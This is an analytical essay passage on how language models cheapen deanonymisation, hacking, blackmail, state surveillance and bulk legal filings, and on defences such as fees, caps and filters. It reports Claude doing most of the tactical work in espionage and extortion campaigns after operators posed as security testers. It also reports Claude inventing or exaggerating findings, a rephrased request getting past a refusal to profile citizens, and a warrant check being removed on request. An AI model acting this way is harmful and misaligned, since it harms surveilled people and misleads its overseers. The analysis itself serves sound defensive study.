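Most of these people were probably easier to find than someone who is trying to hide. A person who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't worried about anonymity, and may reveal more in their posts than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated real-world success for this reason. The scientists are a better test because Anthropic, which had used an AI to interview them for a study, removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts. The agent seems to have identified nine of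 the 33 who discussed their past research, but the researchers had to judge these matches by hand and can't be certain of them.

Identifying people costs a dollar or more per person, which is too expensive for the fraud described earlier, in which an attacker takes an average of 20 cents from everyone approached. But a stalker with one victim in mind could easily afford it, and so could a government that wants to know who its critics are, since running the search on a million accounts would cost between $1 million and $4 million.

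### What happens when the match is wrong

In nearly all these tests, the right answer was somewhere among the candidates. In a real search, many accounts belong to people who aren't in the database at all, and every name the software gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. TPR is the share of those accounts that the software matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of the other accounts for which it names somebody anyway. When π is small, there are so many other accounts that even a tiny FPIR produces more wrong names than right ones. Herley's attacker had the same problem when looking for rare victims.

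Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their method would still work if only one account in 10,000 had a match, finding 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require the software to name someone wrongly for only about one in a million unmatched accounts. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the test would probably have shown no mistakes, but in use the software would name about 11 wrong people for every right one.

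When the police identify the wrong person, most of the harm falls on that person, whereas a fraudster who writes to the wrong person loses a few cents himself. Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of cameras that scans 20 billion vehicles a month and uses AI to send alerts to police within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. At a hypothetical rate of one false alert per ten million scans, police would receive 2,000 false alerts a month. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) describes how police in Arkansas detained a couple with a baby at gunpoint because a licence-plate reader had wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Accurate systems can do harm too, since some officers have used plate readers to stalk former partners.

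### Attacking obscure software and searching each victim's files

Hackers face the tradeoff between quality and scale twice, first when they choose which software to attack and again when they decide what to do with the data they find. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs could weaken the tradeoff in both decisions.

A skilled person needs about as long to understand a program with a thousand users as one with a million. If finding a usable flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to make the search worthwhile. Hardly anyone therefore looked for flaws in obscure software, which kept it fairly safe even when it was badly written.

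Carlini and colleagues had an LLM look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see whether searching such little-used software was affordable. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. To recover that from an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would need to make at least nine cents per user, and more to cover the cost of having someone check the false reports. The researchers thought this was still too expensive in May 2025, but expected prices to fall.

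They also thought LLMs were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but LLMs have since improved at this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment and security products. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. If AI can find flaws in well-defended products, criminals have less reason to target obscure ones.

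Some criminals search obscure software. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, most of which must have had few users, and looked for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. But the operator used a conventional scanning program, so an attacker doesn't need an LLM to search this widely.

The second change is in what thieves do with stolen data. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an LLM could find something to blackmail each victim with. They sorted half a million Enron emails by employee and, for each of the 150 employees, had an LLM describe everyone that person wrote to. The LLM worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. It had to compare many messages to do this, and no keyword search would have found the affair reliably.

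The search would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole company, or $20 per employee if the total were $3,000. It turned up one affair, so a blackmailer would lose money unless such secrets were worth thousands of dollars each. But LLM prices fall quickly. One small model cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding passwords in the same emails. If the cost of the blackmail search fell a hundredfold, it would be 20 cents per employee.

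LLMs also remove some of the protection people had when they wrote in languages other than English. Conventional tools found 21 passwords in emails translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The number that LLMs found varied by no more than about 6% between languages.

Within months, criminals started tailoring their demands to each victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude read the stolen financial records to decide how much to ask for and wrote demands designed to frighten each victim, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). heise online's *Threat report* gives the largest demand as $500,000. The victims were organisations,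 which had always been worth some of an extortionist's time. The case doesn't show that anyone is doing the same to large numbers of private individuals, or that tailored demands make victims more likely to pay.

### Break-ins that AI mostly carried out

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

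Claude also read the data it stole. In one example, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence agency, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, one person could oversee about 20 such jobs at once.

In practice the number would be lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Such errors matter more to a spy than to a criminal, because a false report may mislead the government that receives it, so someone has to check Claude's findings.

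Anthropic found more campaigns of this kind between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares some of them with the two from 2025.

| Campaign | Who ran it | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Group linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached |
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 organisations in a month |
| Espionage, 2026 | Russian-speaking operator, apparently linked to the state | More than 20 organisations targeted, hundreds of gigabytes stolen |
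| Extortion, 2026 | Suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the 2025 extortion case that one person could now do what might once have needed a sophisticated team (OODA Loop). CyberScoop (2026) similarly sums up Anthropic's later findings as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

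The cases support that conclusion for some attackers, but probably not for most. Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. It also says a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. The Cambridge-led study of criminal forums found little sign that AI was turning novices into capable hackers. Anthropic's account and the Cambridge finding can both be true if AI mainly helps people who already know what they want to do.

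Most organisations in the table would have interested a hacker before AI. The activist came closer to paying attention to ordinary people. Working alone with Claude, the activist broke into European political organisations and the companies that served them, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen material with tens of millions of rows from earlier data leaks and built a website where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. Much of this information had already leaked, but it was scattered across files that few people would have searched.

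### Governments watching citizens and exiles

Anthropic also found state-linked groups using Claude for surveillance. It reports that a Chinese unit that watches religious groups once had many teams of analysts but now has a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If each investigation took an analyst a full day (an invented figure), 2,000 a month would require about 100 people. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, and each file noted anything that might give the state leverage over the person.

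In another case, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there. Claude analysed conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Recruiting informants is one of the most labour-intensive jobs in espionage, and this operator did it without a linguist. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

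Even with AI, these agencies seem to concentrate on a small minority. An Iranian organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, which would take a person about 11 working weeks at ten seconds each, and picked out 39 opposition accounts. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about one in 14,000 of the population. This is only one organisation, but it seems to have used AI to find people of interest faster rather than to examine everyone.

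A system in Mali comes closest to monitoring a whole population. A consultant who was probably working with the country's intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and an LLM can write a file on the user of any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the intelligence service already had the platform and runs it with a different model on its own computers.

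This system can affect 25 million people without anyone in Mali's intelligence service reading all their messages. Before, an officer curious about a teacher or a shopkeeper would have needed an analyst's time, and probably a good reason to ask for it. With this system, the officer needs only that person's phone number. Anthropic doesn't report how many files the system has produced, so it's unclear how often officers have used it on ordinary people.

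Claude's safety rules gave uneven protection in these cases. Claude refused to write a report for Chinese police on "stability maintenance", their term for suppressing dissent. When the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. It also refused to profile people for the Iranian groups but helped them build many of their surveillance tools. A request to fix a database looks much the same whether the records are of customers or dissidents. Similarly, Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block attempts to identify anonymous people, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

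### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Democratic governments have the same tools, and a dispute over their use became public in the United States in February 2026. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis among the department's uses of Claude.

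The Department said it would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their systems, according to PPC Land. Anthropic refused to let its systems be used for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It accepted the Department's other uses, which Amodei put at 98% or 99% of the total.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop the two restrictions (ASIS International, *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*). The Pentagon threatened to cancel $200 million in contracts and to label the company a "supply chain risk" (Semafor, *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI*, 2026). Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said that mass domestic surveillance with these systems "is incompatible with democratic values"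 (DW, 2026). Anthropic also said that new contract language from the Department had made "virtually no progress" on preventing such surveillance (Fortune, 2026).

The Department's demand doesn't show that it planned to watch Americans on a large scale, since a buyer may want permission for every lawful use without intending to pursue each one. A reasonable argument for its position is that in a democracy, legislators and courts should decide what the military may do, and a private supplier has no mandate to add its own rules.

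But the law may not forbid much of what AI makes possible. Officials can lawfully read a public post, and nobody needed a law to stop them from reading every post by every citizen, because they didn't have the staff. Lawmakers never noticed this obstacle because it worked, which is the problem Surden describes. If the law permits officials to read each post, "any lawful use" could include reading them all.

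Courts could respond as the Supreme Court did to GPS tracking, but the rule that Bankston and Soltani proposed wouldn't be enough. It compares the cost of collecting information with and without a new technique. When an agency already holds the records, an LLM makes them cheaper to read but not to collect, so courts would have to count the cost of reading too. Anthropic's two restrictions would have limited some of this use by contract, but only for Anthropic's models and only while the customer agreed to them.

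### Why the harm is hard to measure

An LLM can only read text that someone has collected. Lermen and colleagues' method depends on public posts, so it has much less to work with when a person writes little or uses a new name for each subject. Private messages are harder to get, since someone has to intercept them or break into an account or device. The Malian service can intercept them because it has access to the phone networks. A foreign spy or a criminal usually has to break in, though thieves have already taken so many records that some attackers can start with data others have leaked.

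Even where access is easy, secrecy hides the results. People rarely learn that an agency has compiled a file on them, and if the police question them, they may not know why. Anthropic learns little about what happens to the people in files Claude helps write. Some of the harm occurs even when nobody reads the posts, because people who believe that an AI might connect their posts to their names may stop writing about their government, their employer or their health.

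Official statistics probably wouldn't show the change, even in countries that publish them. A count of warrants measures how often agencies ask to collect something, and it could stay the same while they read ten times as much of what they already hold. More useful figures would be how many people an agency compiles files on each year, how many analysts it employs, and how many of those files lead to an arrest or a prosecution. If AI is spreading close attention to ordinary people, the number of files per analyst should rise sharply and the share that leads to either outcome should fall. An independent inspector with access to the agency's records could publish those numbers without naming anyone. For agencies that allow no inspector, the evidence will probably have to come from leaks or from archives that open after a change of government.

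## Are courts and public offices being flooded with plausible filings?

Courts generally have to read what people file, and defendants have to answer it. Courts in several countries now receive many more cases from people without lawyers, and AI is very probably helping to write a growing share of them. It is much harder to tell how many are abusive. Many of the people bringing them may have real grievances and no money for a lawyer.

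### What a lawsuit costs each side

To sue in a US federal court, a person has to explain why that court can hear the case, name a legal basis for the claim, and give enough facts to make it plausible. For most people, this used to require a lawyer or a lot of effort. A judge can dismiss an incoherent complaint fairly quickly, but has to work through one that reads as if a lawyer had written it.

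The table shows how AI changes the costs. Apart from the $405 federal filing fee, the figures are invented. A layperson takes 40 hours to write a complaint without an LLM or 30 minutes with one, and values their time at $20 an hour. The defendant's lawyer, at $300 an hour, then spends 20 hours getting the case dismissed, and the court spends five hours on it.

| | Written by hand | Written with an LLM |
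|---|---|---|
| Filer's time | 40 hours | 30 minutes |
| Filer's cost, including the fee | $1,205 | $415 |
| Defendant's cost | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Work for others per hour of the filer's time | 38 minutes | 50 hours |

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyer, so this defendant would save money by settling even a worthless claim for anything under $6,000. Suppose one such claim in four brings a $2,000 settlement, for an average of $500 per claim. Worthless claims would then lose an average of $705 each when written by hand but make $85 each when written with an LLM, so only the LLM-written claims would meet Herley's condition that an attack must pay for itself.

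Someone who only wants to exhaust an opponent doesn't need a settlement. They can now produce 80 complaints in the 40 hours that one used to take. Dealing with those 80 would take other people 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The filing fees would total $32,400, so the fee is now the main obstacle in federal court, though courts waive it for people who can't afford it.

### Bulk filing before AI

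Companies were filing crude lawsuits in bulk long before LLMs. According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt-collection suits in the United States and aim to win by default. The complaints don't have to be good, because nobody tests the claim if the defendant never responds.

Public comments on proposed rules had the same weakness. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Officials could group identical letters and deal with them together, but comments or lawsuits that are all worded differently take much longer to read.

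### More people are suing without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone representing themselves. That share began to rise about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Fiscal year (ends in September) | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
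|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest total for any year before ChatGPT. They rose most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the first document. They hardly rose in patent and securities cases, which require expertise for months after that document is filed.

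Each case also produces more paperwork. In the first 180 days, the average self-represented case used to generate 16.9 docket entries, which record events such as motions, responses and court orders. By the second quarter of 2025, that average had risen to 23.3. Because the number of these cases had also nearly doubled, their total entries per court rose by 158%. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

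The courts have kept up so far, resolving about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. But they can't easily increase their capacity, because only Congress can add federal judgeships and current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase, because LLMs became available to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Georgetown Law's response offers two other explanations, economic hardship and politics.

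The economic argument is that household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford lawyers. Self-represented filings did rise around the 2008 recession. Georgetown Law puts the increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, but official figures cited in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* show an increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The total for 2025 was 79% above the earlier average.

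In the federal courts, the number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. This counts against the idea that the new cases come mainly from people being sued by creditors, since that should have increased the number of defendants. It doesn't rule out an economic cause, because hardship could still lead people to sue a lender or fight a foreclosure.

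The political argument is that the Trump administration cut back consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. That may help explain why the largest jump came in 2025, but the share had already risen by three percentage points in the fiscal year ending September 2024.

Shah and Levy also ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 200 complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, although Georgetown Law treats them all as filings by people without lawyers. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, because the archive depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

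Georgetown Law also objects that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on kinds of writing they weren't tested on. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI writing. That result doesn't show how much AI writing it misses.

An AI detector may miss many AI-written filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes Stanford University research in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. To choose better settings, the researchers used filings from before ChatGPT and filings in which judges had found invented citations, which are almost certainly AI-written. With this method, they found that the share of self-represented complaints showing signs of AI rose from 19% in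 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed such signs.

These differences matter because the lower estimates are too small to explain the surge. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked instead for typical AI vocabulary, unusually even sentence lengths and a wide range of words. An extra 13.9% of free-form complaints in two large categories had these features, compared with complaints from before ChatGPT. But self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. If the 13.9% held for all the later complaints, and none of those cases would have been filed without AI, AI would account for only about two-fifths of the rise. The Santa Clara figures suggest that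 the true share of AI-written complaints is much higher, and a chatbot can also persuade someone to sue without writing the complaint.

AI is therefore probably a major cause of the increase in federal cases, though nobody can yet put a reliable number on its share.

### Are the new cases any good?

Shah and Levy found little change in how cases end, although easier drafting might be expected to bring in weaker ones. Among self-represented cases resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

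Losses fell and settlements rose, which Georgetown Law interprets as a possible sign of improvement. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and losses and dismissals combined fell only from 79% to 76%. These figures also exclude cases that take longer than six months.

Cohen-Sasson compared AI-flagged complaints directly with others and found that the flagged ones did worse. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 for the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. More of them also ended before the defendant answered. Flagged complaints won 6.4% of judgments and the others won 8.4%, but the first figure is based on only three wins in 47 judgments, so the difference means little.

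The two studies are compatible. If roughly one complaint in six is flagged, and flagged complaints fail 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

This doesn't show that using AI makes a case weaker. People whose claims lawyers have already turned down may be especially likely to try a chatbot, and their cases would have done badly anyway. The test may also have missed some of the better AI-assisted complaints because the plaintiffs rewrote the text in their own words.

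Law Gazette's *The low down* argues that chatbots also lead some people to overestimate the strength of their case, because the chatbots favour the person asking and are given only one side of the story. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that lawyers are finding invented citations and long-discredited arguments throughout recent suits against companies that collect mortgage payments. Many of these lawyers presumably work for the defendants, but defendants still have to answer discredited arguments.

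### British employment tribunals

Some judges in the employment tribunals of England and Wales, which hear disputes between workers and employers, blame AI for a rise in claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims rose by 39% in a year. But judges have also described the evidence that AI is making claims more complex as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

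The backlog is a poor measure of AI's effect because the tribunals have also been closing fewer cases. BCLP's *Record backlog at the employment tribunal in England and Wales* reports 45,751 open cases in January 2025 and 68,192 a year later. Over that year, tribunals closed 27,398 cases, 19.6% fewer than in the year before. At the earlier pace, they would have closed about 6,700 more, which is 30% of the increase in the backlog. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) goes further and attributes the backlog to reduced capacity, noting that tribunals once handled considerably more cases than they receive now.

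The best sign of AI's influence is a rise in applications for interim relief. Workers who claim they were dismissed for certain reasons, such as whistleblowing, can apply for this order, which can keep their pay going until the full hearing. Few people used to know about it, and applications rarely succeed. didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* reports that applications have increased a hundredfold, and that tribunal offices now receive 20 a month, mostly from people without lawyers. More dismissals or a weak economy should increase claims of many kinds, but could hardly explain a hundredfold rise in this one. Chatbots could explain it if they mention interim relief to everyone who asks about being fired.

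Applications for interim relief can also cause trouble in bulk, even when each is reasonable. Tribunals have to hear them quickly, so each one delays somebody who is already waiting. Linklaters' *Employment tribunal claims* says some claims take more than two years to get a hearing date.

Other institutions report similar increases, with less evidence about the cause. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving self-represented people in its latest financial year, up from 477, but its figures don't link the rise to AI (EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)). In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) ask whether AI is part of the reason for the growing demand on Britain's public ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about government services.

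### Repeat litigants and invented citations

The surge seems to come mostly from new filers rather than a few obsessive people. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Some of these people may have sued before in other courts. Shah and Levy's unpublished analysis of surnames also suggests that existing litigants are filing more often, but that newcomers account for much more of the growth.

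A single persistent litigant can still do a lot of damage. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled and then file dozens of pointless documents. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Whatever the court decides, the insurer had to pay lawyers to respond to documents that may have taken minutes to write.

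Courts have mostly punished AI misuse when it produced something demonstrably false. LLMs sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers and self-represented people have cited them in filings. In 2024, a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 after finding that 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious.

Such penalties haven't stopped the practice. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material made up by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of that growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. The total is also small compared with the number of lawsuits. It is weak evidence of abuse, since most people who cite an imaginary case have presumably been careless, and anyone filing in bad faith would do better to cite real cases.

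Invented citations add to the reader's work because they look like real ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted. The best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better, but with that system a clerk would still have to check every warning.

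### Public comments, records requests and bug reports

Public officials face the same problem when they must consider comments on a proposed rule. In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area, proposed rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against them, and its board rejected the rules seven to five. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had generated the comments with CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning service. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the comments.

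We can't tell whether the comments changed any votes, since gas companies and others were also lobbying against the rules. We also don't know how many of the 20,000 people had agreed to take part. Clicking a button to send an AI-written letter you agree with is much like signing a form letter. But an official who receives 20,000 different letters may think that 20,000 people each cared enough to write one.

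AI may make less difference to the first message in a public records request, because a person could always write "send me every email about the new road" in a few seconds and leave an official to search for days. AI helps more with later steps, such as challenging a refusal in legal language or splitting one request into fifty. Complaints to public bodies work in a similar way. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes British public bodies struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints, but there are few good counts of AI-assisted requests or complaints.

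The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a huge number of devices and programs, used to pay people who reported security flaws. A report may take seconds to generate, but a maintainer can spend hours checking whether the flaw exists. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. He ended the payments in January 2026, mainly to remove the incentive to submit junk.

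By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that poor AI reports had largely given way to a flood of often very good ones, and that he was spending hours a day on them. These reports made curl safer, but they took up even more of his time than the poor ones because he couldn't dismiss them at a glance. As LLMs get better at law, courts may face the same difficulty.

### Telling abuse from access

As Surden warned, the price of a lawyer kept out good claims along with bad ones. Suppose an employer owes a worker $3,000 and a lawyer would charge $5,000 to recover it. Before LLMs, the worker would probably have let the claim go. If the worker now files it, the court has another case to handle and the employer has another legal bill, just as they would if the claim were invented.

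The outcome figures don't distinguish between these two cases. Each quarter, more than 900 self-represented federal cases now settle within 180 days, up from about 390. Some of those settlements must give people money they were owed and would never otherwise have received. Others may come from defendants who, like the one in the table, found it cheaper to settle a worthless claim than to fight it. Dismissals are also ambiguous, because a judge may dismiss a real grievance that someone filed in the wrong court or described badly.

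Many of the new plaintiffs may be people who can afford the $405 filing fee but not a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. The total rose so much that the number with waivers still grew by about 30%, but the number who paid the fee grew by about 70%, so the newcomers don't seem to be mainly the poorest people.

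Companies can also abuse the ease of filing, but the federal figures capture little of this because most debt-collection suits go to state courts. Georgetown Law cites evidence that corporate filers are already using AI there. The burden in these cases falls on the person being sued, who may lose by failing to answer. An LLM that helps them write an answer could be valuable.

In a better study, researchers would take complaints from before and after ChatGPT, remove the dates and names, and have experienced lawyers judge whether each describes a claim worth hearing. They would also ask the filers whether they had tried to find a lawyer and whether they would have sued without AI. If most of the additional complaints were worth hearing, the problem would be more a shortage of judges than abuse of the courts.

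## What can make abuse costly again?

An attack stops being scalable, in Herley's sense, as soon as the attacker has to pay something for every attempt. If it costs F to set up and c for each target, the total cost of attacking N people is

C(N) = F + cN

When the number of targets, N, is large, the fixed cost F hardly matters, and doubling N almost doubles the total cost. Others had already proposed a small charge for email, and Herley thought it worth asking whether charges could also deter other mass attacks.

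However, an attack that doesn't scale can still make money. In the earlier example, each attempt costs the attacker three cents, and one person in 10,000 loses $2,000. The attacker therefore takes an average of 20 cents per person, of which 17 cents is profit. To make this attack unprofitable, defenders would have to add 17 cents to the cost of each attempt or cut the takings by 85%. These two figures are a rough standard for judging each defence, though frauds with larger losses would need stronger defences.

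### Postage, fees and caps

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle before sending each email. The recipient's computer could quickly check the answer. If the puzzle took ten seconds, most people would hardly notice, but a spammer would need more than three years of computing time to send ten million messages.

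Criminals can get round this by stealing the computing time. With 10,000 hijacked computers, they could solve all ten million puzzles in under three hours.

Charging senders for each email also encourages them to tailor their messages. At the costs and click rates in the phishing experiments, a click costs less with generic emails than with AI-tailored ones. An extra charge of one cent per email would bring both to about 50 cents a click, and any higher charge would make the tailored emails cheaper per click. The charge would therefore reduce spam, but the remaining emails might be more convincing.

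Some technical defences make more work for attackers without honest users noticing. Herley's example is address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places in a computer's memory. An attacker therefore cannot rely on the same exploit working unchanged on every machine.

Institutions that have to read what people send them can charge a fee, as courts do, or limit how much each person may submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee also published the submissions with the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining each paper.

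STOC still received 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two meetings. The rules may have prevented some submissions, but a cap of five affects only people who would have submitted six or more, and making a video is little work compared with the career benefit of a STOC paper. The rules may have been more useful for judging papers than for reducing their number, since a video can reveal that an author doesn't understand the proof.

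Caps can also be hard on newcomers. For 2027, the machine-learning conference ICLR lets most authors submit up to 20 papers, but anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one. Without the stricter limit, people could presumably evade the cap by adding new names to their papers. But it means a new student with two good papers has to choose between them, even though an established researcher may submit 20 weak ones.

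Fees are hardest on people with little money, and waiving fees for the poor gives abusers a way to avoid them too. A charge of one cent per email would cost someone who sends 20 emails a day $73 a year. A charity would pay $100 each time it emailed 10,000 supporters, even if they wanted the email.

Caps and bans work only if people can't come back under another name, which is why websites check identities. These checks exclude people without documents and endanger those with good reasons to hide their names, such as whistleblowers. Criminals can also get around them. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scammers often set up profiles with purchased identities, which cost $70 to $100. For that price to amount to at least 17 cents per person approached, a website would have to remove each profile before it had contacted about 400 to 600 people.

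### Filters that read the messages

AI can also screen messages for their recipients. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. Such a filter would easily meet the 85% standard if it worked as well on real email.

The result for false alarms is weak because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, so the true rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable for most people. Most of the phishing emails were also AI-written messages to invented people, and the model caught all the AI-written emails but only 81% of ordinary phishing. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails aimed at real people. Nobody had written the emails to get past these models, but a criminal could test drafts on the same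 model before sending them.

Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9. In the running example, each attack costs its target an average of 20 cents, so screening would pay for itself only if at least 15 of every 1,000 emails were such attacks at the lowest price, or 45 at the highest. A company that could lose $100,000 to a false invoice would find screening worthwhile even if attacks were much rarer. Heiding and colleagues estimate that most of the models they tested would already prevent more losses than they cost to run.

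Filters did much worse on romance-baiting scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 week-long chats. An LLM wrote the chats to cover the friendly stages of the scam, and experts checked a random 40% of them. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the chats, but the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake and put the detection rate at 0.0%. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

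A phishing email has to include a request, so one message usually has both the request and a suspicious sender. In a long con, the early messages are innocent, and a filter that blocked them would also block ordinary messages between friends. Meta's tool did flag 97.6% of invented tax scams, which use threats and urgent language. The other two tools flagged none of these, because their makers designed them to find abusive language, not fraud.

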